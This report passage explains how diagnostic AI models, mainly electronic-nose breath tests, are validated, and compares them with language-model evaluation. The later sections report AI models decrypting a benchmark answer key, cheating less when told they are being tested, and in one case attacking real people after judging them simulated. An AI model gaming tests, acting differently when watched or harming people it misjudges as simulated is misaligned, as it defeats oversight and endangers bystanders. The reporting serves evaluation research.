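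That figure is an average, so roughly half of studies with 1,800 people would find fewer than 72 infections. The organisers can plan for about 2,100 people, which gives them about a 90% chance of finding enough, or keep recruiting until they have found 72 infections.

A pass mark that allows no misses also makes it hard for good tests to pass. The table shows the effect of allowing one or two. In every row, a test with a true sensitivity of 95% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

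| Misses allowed | Infected people needed | Participants at 4% prevalence | Chance that a test with 99% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1,800 | 48% |
| 1 | 110 | 2,750 | 70% |
| 2 | 142 | 3,550 | 83% |

Even an excellent test would fail the smallest study about half the time, so a team that has one would do well to pay for the larger study. The Dutch experts could allow four misses in 100 because they set the minimum sensitivity at 90% rather than 95%. They calculated that a test with a true sensitivity of 97% would still fail about 18% of the time.

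Unusable samples increase the required sample size further. *REducing Colonoscopies in patients without significant bowEl DiseasE*, the protocol for a British study that includes VOC analysis, bases its sample size on 200 people with significant bowel disease. The researchers expected 19% of participants to have it, so they needed 1,053 people. They also expected only about 55% to return usable stool and urine samples, which raised the target to 1,915.

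In *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity*, a simulation of COVID-19 test evaluations, the results improved little once the sample exceeded about 250. Beyond that size, money is probably better spent on adding another site than on recruiting more people at the same one.

Results for single sites are much less precise than the pooled result. If 72 infected people are spread evenly over three sites and the test detects them all, the lower confidence bound for sensitivity is 95% overall but only 86% at each site. Requiring 95% at every site would triple the size of the study. A smaller study can require 95% overall and set a lower minimum for each site, so that good results at two sites can't make up for a poor result at the third.

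### When the AUC holds but the threshold fails

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% risk of cancer for each of 100 people, about 20 of them have cancer. The AUC can't reveal poor calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a model's scores average 0 in healthy people and 2 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and a score above 1 counts as positive. Sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and the AUC is 0.92. At a new hospital, humid air raises every score by 1. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.92, but sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity falls to 50%. If drier air lowers every score by 1 instead, the test misses half the ill people. In both cases, the model would look successful in a validation study that reported only the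 AUC.

The same thing happened on a large scale with EuroSCORE, a model surgeons use to predict a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so the model still ranked patients about as well as before, even though it now predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred.

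Two numbers summarise most calibration errors. One is the ratio of observed to expected cases, which should be 1. The other is the calibration slope, b in this formula:

log odds of the observed rate = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an observed rate of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% to a rate of 25%. Overfitting commonly causes this pattern.

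Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Across 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, it had a slope of 0.50, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65. For a new group, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or about half as many.

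A study needs more people to check calibration than to estimate an AUC. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 people, of whom about 43 became seriously ill. Among people with a predicted risk below 5%, the apparent rate of serious illness ranged from 0% to about 30% across the studies. They calculated that, for this model, estimating the AUC would take 347 people, but properly checking calibration would take 949, including 408 who became seriously ill. A common rule of thumb is only 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, and the mesothelioma test's external group, with 123 people in all, was smaller than that. Riley and colleagues consider the rule a starting point at best, since the right number depends on the model and the setting.

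Many electronic noses give a score instead of a probability. An Aeonose score of −0.63, for example, is not a predicted risk that researchers can compare with the observed rate of disease, so they have to report sensitivity and specificity at the frozen threshold.

Collins and colleagues consider a model's calibration more likely to fail on new patients than its ability to rank them. In breath testing, however, the large failures, such as those in van Riswijk's study and in Taipei, were in ranking. A hospital can tell which problem it has if the validation reports both the AUC and the results at the threshold.

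### Leaving out one site at a time

A team with data from several sites can learn a lot from leave-one-site-out testing before it starts an external validation. The team builds the model on all the sites but one, tests it on the remaining site, and repeats this until each site has been the test site once. Van Calster and colleagues call this method internal–external cross-validation. It is blocked cross-validation with the site as the block.

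Testing a model at a site left out of its training removes an advantage that a random split gives to a bad model. Suppose a study recruits equal numbers of people at a cancer centre, where 80% of the participants are ill, and at a local clinic, where 10% are. A classifier that recognises only the air of each building can label everyone at the centre ill and everyone at the clinic healthy, and a random split will show about 85% accuracy. When the researchers test the model only on people from the building they left out, the air no longer separates ill from healthy, and the AUC is about 0.5.

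Lee and colleagues did this with two Taiwanese hospitals, training their lung cancer model at each and testing it at the other. Two sites were enough to show that the model's accuracy collapsed, but not to estimate how accuracy varies from one hospital to the next. With more sites, the spread of the results is often more useful than their average. For example, AUCs of 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.62 average 0.83, which hides how much worse the model did at the fourth hospital.

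A model's AUC can be low at one site because the patients there resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank, even if the model has learned nothing false. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart and vascular disease, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the new median to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

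Leave-one-site-out testing can't replace an external validation, because the sites in one project usually share a protocol, a device type and a research team. It also doesn't test the final model, which is built on data from all the sites. And if the team tries many versions and reports the best result, that result will overstate the model's accuracy, as with any other kind of tuning. The method is best for deciding whether a model is worth validating externally.

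### What the reporting and appraisal tools cover

Three recent tools apply to studies of this kind. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they build or test a prediction model, and replaces a 2015 list. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which replaces a 2019 version, gives reviewers 18 questions for judging whether a test of a model is biased and another 16 about how researchers built the model. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is the newest, and fits breath tests most directly because it concerns diagnosis.

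The table compares the first two with the procedure for an external validation.

| Point | What authors report under TRIPOD+AI | What reviewers judge under PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Purpose, users and target population | Whether the study matches the reviewer's intended use |
| Frozen model | How they calculated predictions, and any updating | No question |
| Threshold | How they chose it, in development studies only | No question |
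| Pass mark | No item | No question |
| Registration | The register and number, or that they did not register | No question |
| Enrolment | Entry criteria and the flow of participants | Whether the participants are representative |
| Number of people | How they chose it and why it was enough | Whether it was reasonable |
| Blinding | Any blinding they used | Whether testers and diagnosing doctors worked without each other's results |
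| Failed measurements | How they handled missing data, and why they left any out | Whether they handled missing data appropriately |
| Calibration | Which performance measures they used, and why | Whether the measures were appropriate, with calibration as an example |
| Results by site | Only if they examined them | No question |

PROBAST+AI covers leakage well, because reviewers judge whether the researchers kept training and test data apart and repeated every step of model-building during cross-validation. But none of the 18 questions directly covers whether a team moved the threshold after seeing the new patients' results, chose a pass mark to suit those results or pooled a failing site with two good ones. Moons and colleagues also let reviewers lower a rating from high to low risk of bias for a model that has had no external validation, if the data set was large, the internal validation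 was sound and nothing else raised concern. That may be reasonable for a model based on age and blood pressure, but it is too generous for an electronic nose, whose readings can change from one hospital to the next.

TRIPOD+AI deliberately covers only reporting. Collins and colleagues state that it does not prescribe how to test a model and is not a way to grade quality. A study can therefore comply fully without being registered or giving separate results for each site. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, notes that a completely reported study can still have the wrong control group or the same people in its training and test data.

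STARD-AI adds items on the origin of the data, labelling, preprocessing and external evaluation to an older checklist for diagnostic studies, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental imaging. It too is a reporting guideline, so it governs what authors disclose and sets no standard for how well a test must perform. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length and lack of detailed instructions among its weaknesses.

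The tools are still worth using, because many studies don't meet even their standards. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* used PROBAST+AI and rated 89.9% of the studies at high risk of bias in how they tested their models. A regulator or hospital that wants a frozen threshold, a registered pass mark and results by site will have to require them separately.

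### Whether a model is ever validated in general

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One external validation is therefore a snapshot, and a good result can't justify calling the model "externally valid". They want more validation studies, including a local one before any hospital adopts a model. They also question some journals' requirement that every paper on a new model include an external validation, because a team can meet it by reporting only the setting where the model did well.

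Success at several varied sites supports a wider claim than success at one. Van Calster and colleagues largely accept this. They say that good results in tens of locations, with recent data and little variation between locations, would be important and reassuring, but would not guarantee good results at the next location.

The formula for missed infections can be applied to sites instead of patients to estimate roughly how much more widely the claim holds. If a test passes at all of k sites chosen at random from the places where people will use it, the lower bound on the share of such places where it would pass is 0.025^(1/k). The bound is 29% for three sites, 69% for ten and 88% for thirty. The Dutch COVID-19 test had results from only one new site, which gives a bound of 2.5% and so almost no information about other sites.

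This calculation doesn't account for how far the test exceeded the minimum. Ten sites with sensitivities between 97% and 99% are better evidence than ten that barely reached it. But the calculation is also valid only if the sites were chosen at random, and hospitals that volunteer for research probably have keener staff and better equipment than most. Several centres in one city, tested in one season by one team, may provide little more evidence than a single centre.

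The reply therefore holds for new places, provided the study sites differ in the ways that future sites will. It is weaker for later periods, because a study can only use data from the past. Testing at thirty hospitals in 2020 could not have shown how a COVID-19 breath test would perform with Omicron or in a vaccinated population. Knowing why a test works helps more here than adding sites. If chemists know which compound the disease produces and how, they can at least predict which changes would affect the test.

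A validated test should therefore come with a statement of the conditions under which it was validated. A hospital learns very little from "validated for COVID-19". It would learn far more if told that version 2 of the model, on 12 production devices at six public test centres between March and June, detected at least 95% of infections among adults with symptoms. The hospital could then check which of those conditions differ from its own.

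## The same faults in other AI systems

Electronic noses have weaknesses that most instruments lack, such as sensors that drift and react to humidity. But models that work from X-rays, voice recordings and hospital records, without gas sensors, have failed on new people in similar ways. These weaknesses therefore can't explain all the failures, which makes the problems with electronic noses relevant to people who build other AI systems.

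### X-rays that revealed the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They kept each patient's NIH or Mount Sinai images together, in either the training set or the test set. They did not train any pneumonia model on the Indiana images, so these served as an external test. The table gives the AUCs.

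| Trained on | New NIH patients | New Mount Sinai patients | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When the team combined the new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai into one test set, the model trained on both had an AUC of 0.931. This was far above its AUC within either hospital, so the extra accuracy came from comparing patients at one hospital with patients at the other. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, whatever the X-ray showed, had an AUC of 0.861.

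A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals, partly because it used details such as the labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech's team assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When the rate was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, the AUC rose on mixed data but did not improve in Indiana.

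The mixed test data exaggerated the model's accuracy, but mixing the training data may have helped. Of the three models, the one trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so this could be chance. The three sources also labelled pneumonia differently (two used different software and one did it by hand), which may explain some of the accuracy lost between hospitals.

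### COVID-19 X-rays

Two years later, many teams made a cruder version of the same mistake when they built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published papers took their comparison images from a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the infected patients were adults, a model could do well just by distinguishing adults from small children.

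DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models on one collection of X-rays. The models did well on held-back images from that collection but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Models trained on a collection from a single region, which the team had expected to contain fewer misleading clues, also did well on their own data and badly elsewhere.

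Removing the known clues may not stop a model from using others. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* avoided the large age differences and low-quality images of earlier studies and cropped each image to the lungs, but its models could still use differences between the sources. The paper suggests that very ill patients may have been X-rayed lying down while others stood, or that a COVID-19 ward may have had its own machine.

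Models can also identify a disease from signs of its treatment. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes models for collapsed lung that relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers excluded images with drains, performance fell. Like a breath test that detects a drug, such a model is least useful for patients who still need a diagnosis.

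Few if any COVID-19 imaging models seem to have been ready for use on patients. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, which found that the models it examined had no potential clinical use because of methodological flaws and biases.

### Coughs and voices

Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers reporting evidence that AI could detect COVID-19 from sound, 44 of them with an AUC or similar score above 0.90. They then ran a much larger study with the British government. Between March 2021 and March 2022, 67,842 volunteers with PCR results, 23,514 of whom were infected, recorded themselves on a website. The team fixed its analysis plan in advance.

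The best classifier, which used recordings of a spoken sentence, had an AUC of 0.846 on a random split. But many of the volunteers came from the national testing service, where most people had taken a test because they had symptoms. As a result, symptoms were much more strongly correlated with infection in the study (0.66) than in a random sample of the public with 2% infected (about 0.15). A classifier that could detect symptoms from a voice therefore had a large advantage.

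Coppock's team next built a test set in which infected and uninfected people matched in age, gender and reported symptoms. The AUC fell to 0.619. When they also trained the classifier on matched data, the AUC rose only to 0.635.

Matching on symptoms removes a real effect of the disease, because COVID-19 causes coughing. Coppock and colleagues removed it on purpose, since people can report a cough in a questionnaire. They also tested the classifier without such matching, on a group selected to resemble the general population, in which 65% of the infected people and 20% of the others had symptoms. In that group, the AUC was 0.733 for audio, 0.757 for a model using symptoms and personal details, and 0.787 for both combined. In a separate data set from another team, the symptoms model had an AUC of 0.81 and the audio classifier 0.68.

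So audio did carry some information, and adding it to the questionnaire helped slightly. To see whether the gain would matter, the team estimated how many infections each test would prevent. If a missed infection causes no extra harm, their formula reduces to:

Benefit per test = p × sensitivity × (R − c) − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × c

Here p is the share of people infected, R is the number of infections prevented by isolating one infected person, and c is the harm of isolating one person, infected or not, measured in infections. For a test with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, with p at 2% and R at 1, 1,000 tests have a net benefit of about eight prevented infections if c is 0.02. If c is 0.2, they do net harm equal to about 30 infections, because so many healthy people have to isolate. Across the values that Coppock and colleagues tried, neither the questionnaire alone nor the combined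 model was always better, even though the combined model had the higher AUC.

The remaining AUC of 0.62 might come from something unmeasured, such as the room where people made the recording. In an exploratory analysis, the team removed recordings they suspected the classifier had identified through such clues, and performance fell almost to chance. This is weak evidence because a classifier had labelled the removed recordings correctly, so removing them would lower performance anyway.

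### A sepsis model that improved

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One suspected fault was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the score partly reflected their suspicions.

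Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. Each health system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past records. The researchers used data collected after installation, while the old version ran silently on the same patients.

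| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that detects 60% of the sepsis cases analysed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began too early | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version from its own tests at three sites, and the new version ranked patients similarly well or better at the four health systems. The old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. Because each site had adjusted the model to its own patients, the study is better evidence for Epic's updating procedure than for any single fixed model. It also shows why a hospital shouldn't copy another's threshold, since detecting the same share of cases required a threshold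 of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory.

The highest AUCs may partly reflect patients who were easier to classify. At Emory and MetroHealth the median visit lasted about five hours, compared with roughly a day in Michigan and Oregon. Many of those short visits were probably for minor problems, which are easy to distinguish from sepsis.

The sensitivity of 60% leaves out some of the most urgent cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who had met the criteria for sepsis by then. The model can't warn doctors about these patients. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity to 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory.

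According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version still uses medication records, so it might benefit from what doctors already suspect. To check this, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The study's definition of sepsis is a harder problem, because it requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help create a case that counts as a correct prediction. After installation, sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests this effect was small.

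Although the model ranked patients well, most alerts were false, and only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. The researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model locally and silence repeated alerts. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

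### Test questions in the training data

General-purpose language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where researchers also publish their tests. If a model has trained on a test's questions and answers, this leakage, which developers call contamination, inflates its score.

The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which small programs called unit tests then accept or reject (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Developers of leading models quoted their scores in most major releases until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended another. Brand and Denain, who reviewed it for Epoch AI,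 also rate its contamination risk as high.

The benchmark had a second fault, which pushed scores down. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model could score above 84%, because a faulty test may still accept some correct solutions. But such a test is most likely to accept a solution that resembles the original one, so near 84% a higher score may reflect memory more than skill.

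Passing the unit tests is also a weaker standard than the one programmers use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain three of the projects to review solutions that had passed. The reviewers would have rejected many of these solutions.

Answers can also leak during the test. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, but papers and blog posts there contain some of the test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answer key. To prevent similar problems on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution.

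A breath researcher who discovers leakage can split the data again and refit the model in an afternoon, but retraining a large language model to remove one benchmark from its training data would cost far too much. Evaluators therefore need new or secret questions. The best protection is a problem that nobody has solved. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI's part in computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Contamination can't explain these results, because there was no earlier solution to copy.

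### Right once, but not every time

Kelly's team at Google studied a different weakness, inconsistency. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries.

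Much of this gap is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right 61% of the time. The lower figure is the relevant one for anyone who uses a model for a long series of steps without checking each one.

This problem was much worse in the breath test for bowel cancer, where two tests of the same person agreed poorly. In both cases, average accuracy does not show how often a second try would give a different answer.

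The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the 85.8% does not estimate reliability in ordinary use. This selection makes models look worse than they are, unlike studies of very ill patients and healthy volunteers, which make a test look better. It works well for finding weaknesses, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images.

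### Models that respond to being tested

A language model can often tell that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures on this. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

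AI models may behave well only while someone is testing them, and a small experiment on another Anthropic model gives some support for this concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task.

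Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test improved its performance substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose made its performance worse.

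These results may be compatible. The line peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, so it revealed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. The models and tasks also differed. Together the studies suggest that counting how often a model detects a test is not enough, because detection can change the model's behaviour a lot, not at all, or in the opposite direction from what people expect.

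One remedy is to test models on real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between OpenAI's users and an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. This resembles enrolling consecutive patients instead of picking interesting cases. The new model identified these conversations as tests about as rarely as it did conversations in real use, and far less often than it did ordinary evaluations.

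The team used these replies to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, fixing the predictions before looking at the data from real use. Across several releases, the team could compare predictions for 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, and it predicted the direction of the change correctly for 12. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right for seven. But on the preregistered measure, the GPT-5.4 predictions were no better overall than assuming that the rates would be the same as the previous model's. The worst prediction was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough, including the tools the model could use.

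Outsiders can rarely repeat such a study, because OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection of conversations, which gave weaker but still useful predictions.

### Where the comparison fails

A breath classifier does one task, and a colonoscopy or a PCR test can show whether its answer was right. Researchers can define and recruit the group in which they measure its sensitivity. People use a general model for tasks that nobody listed in advance, so it has no single intended-use population and no single accuracy. Even the OpenAI study, which covered 1.3 million conversations, left out business customers, programming tools and any conversation with an attached file.

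Many tasks also lack an independent reference. Williams and colleagues used another OpenAI model to classify each reply as misbehaviour or not. If that model makes the same mistakes before and after release, the predicted rate of misbehaviour can match the observed rate even though both are wrong. The diagnoses in breath studies can be wrong too, but few of these studies use one breath test to check another.

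A general model is also harder to freeze. A laboratory can preserve a breath classifier as a few files and a threshold. A language model's results also depend on its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them. When Epoch AI upgraded this software and raised its limits in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher on SWE-bench Verified. A hospital or company that tests a model with one set of tools and installs it with another has in effect changed the device after testing it.

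The largest difference is that a general model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a breath classifier gives the same score to the same readings in a study and in a clinic, although staff may take more care during the study. Medical researchers use blinding to keep people's expectations from affecting the results, and evaluators of a general model would have to keep the model from knowing that it is being tested. Testing it at more sites won't help if it recognises the test at every one.

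A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

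## Deciding whether to deploy: evidence, staged release and monitoring

Somebody has to decide whether a model's test results justify using it on patients. In industries where a failure can kill, developers often set out their reasons in a document that others can challenge, called a safety case or, more generally, an assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

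### A claim, an argument and evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, then divides it into smaller claims that each need evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for building such a case for machine learning. Developers first define the system the model will work in and the harm it could do there, and turn these into requirements for the model. They then collect evidence about the data, the training, the tests on new inputs and the installed system. The argument holds only in the setting the case describes, so a hospital can't simply adopt a case written for another hospital.

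Writing the case down also exposes its assumptions. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that a documented case makes it easier for others to question the evidence.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a breath test on adults with blood in the stool and cancel the colonoscopy of anyone who tests negative. The main claim is that the test detects at least 95% of cancers and gives a negative result to at least half of the people without cancer. If 5% of those tested have cancer, a negative result then lowers a person's risk to about 0.5%. No existing breath test could support this claim. The Aeonose model that van Riswijk's team tried on such people found only 39.5% of the cancers.

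| Smaller claim | Evidence | Fault that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The measured accuracy comes from people who had no influence on the model | A frozen model and a later group of patients | Leakage |
| The score responds to cancer, not to something that accompanies it | Room-air controls, mixed order of testing, comparison with a model of age and smoking | Confounding |
| The people in the study resemble those who will take the test | Consecutive patients with blood in the stool, all due for a colonoscopy | Patient selection |
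| The test works with this hospital's devices, air and staff, and will continue to | Results for each site, a local trial, monitoring | Site shift |
| Staff and patients act on the result as planned | A period of limited use | None of the four |

The last row is easy to forget. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that an argument about the model alone does not fully cover how clinicians use it. For example, a patient with a negative breath test might ignore new symptoms for a year.

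An assurance case can look complete and still be wrong. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that developers overestimate safety if they ignore the quality of the test data or use the system outside its intended scope. The remedy is to have someone who gains nothing from approval challenge each row of the case.

A case for deployment can use evidence other than accuracy. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examines a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The team defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and counted them in 984,269 moments from past hospital records. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions, and the model would have made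 20,079. After the team retrained the model with a penalty for these decisions, it would have made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made.

Naming the hazards in advance was useful because anyone can dispute the list. The counts are weaker evidence. The team counted the retrained model's decisions on the same data used to train it, so new patients might not see the same gain. Doctors also gave little or no treatment in more than half of the moments with very low blood pressure, and Festor and colleagues suggest some had chosen to tolerate the low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the "dangerous" decisions may therefore have been reasonable.

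### Four stages of release

A hospital can't collect all of this evidence before the first patient takes the test, but it can limit the harm while it collects the rest. The table gives a possible plan for the bowel cancer test, assuming that 5% of the people tested have cancer.

| Stage | Pass mark | Stopping rule | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: everyone has a colonoscopy, and nobody treating them sees the breath result | At most 2 missed among 142 cancers, and at least 50% of the others cleared | A third missed cancer | Chair of an independent committee |
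| Local acceptance: the same, with 200 patients at each new hospital | At least 45% of the people without cancer cleared, and at most 10% of breaths unusable | A failed device check, or a difference in room air between patient groups | Head of endoscopy at that hospital |
| Limited use: positive results move people up the queue, but everyone still has a colonoscopy | At most 2 missed among 60 cancers | Two misses among the first 20 cancers | Head of endoscopy |
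| Wider use: people who test negative go home, except for a random 10% who have a colonoscopy | Fewer than 2 cancers in that 10% for every 1,000 people tested | Two or more | Medical director |

The plan should list these people by name, with a deputy for each. They need the power to stop the test the same day, without the manufacturer's agreement. None of them should have a budget or reputation that depends on the test's success.

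Silent running needs about 2,840 people. Ten hospitals that each see 20 suitable patients a week could finish it in 14 or 15 weeks. A bad test would fail much sooner. If it missed 60% of cancers, as the Aeonose did, the third miss would come after about five cancer cases, or roughly 100 people tested.

A local acceptance check on 200 patients can't confirm sensitivity, because only about ten of them have cancer. Even if the test finds all ten, its true sensitivity could be as low as 69%. But the other 190 people give a fairly good estimate of specificity. A test with a true specificity of 50% would pass the check about nine times in ten, and one with a specificity of only 35% would almost never pass. In the Dutch COVID-19 rollout, specificity fell so far that a check of this size at the first centre would have shown it within days.

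The limited-use stage shows how people act on the results. A nurse who knows that a positive result moves a worried patient up the queue may repeat a negative test until it changes. Silent running can't reveal this because the results have no consequences. A test with 90% sensitivity would fail the limited-use stage about 95% of the time, but a test with exactly 95% sensitivity would also fail more often than not. The early stopping rule catches larger drops in sensitivity. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the chance of at least two misses among the first 20 cancers would be 93%, compared with 2% for a test with 99% sensitivity.

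An updated model returns to an earlier stage of the release. How far back it goes depends on the change, but a model with new weights should run silently again.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it refers severe cases to a doctor.

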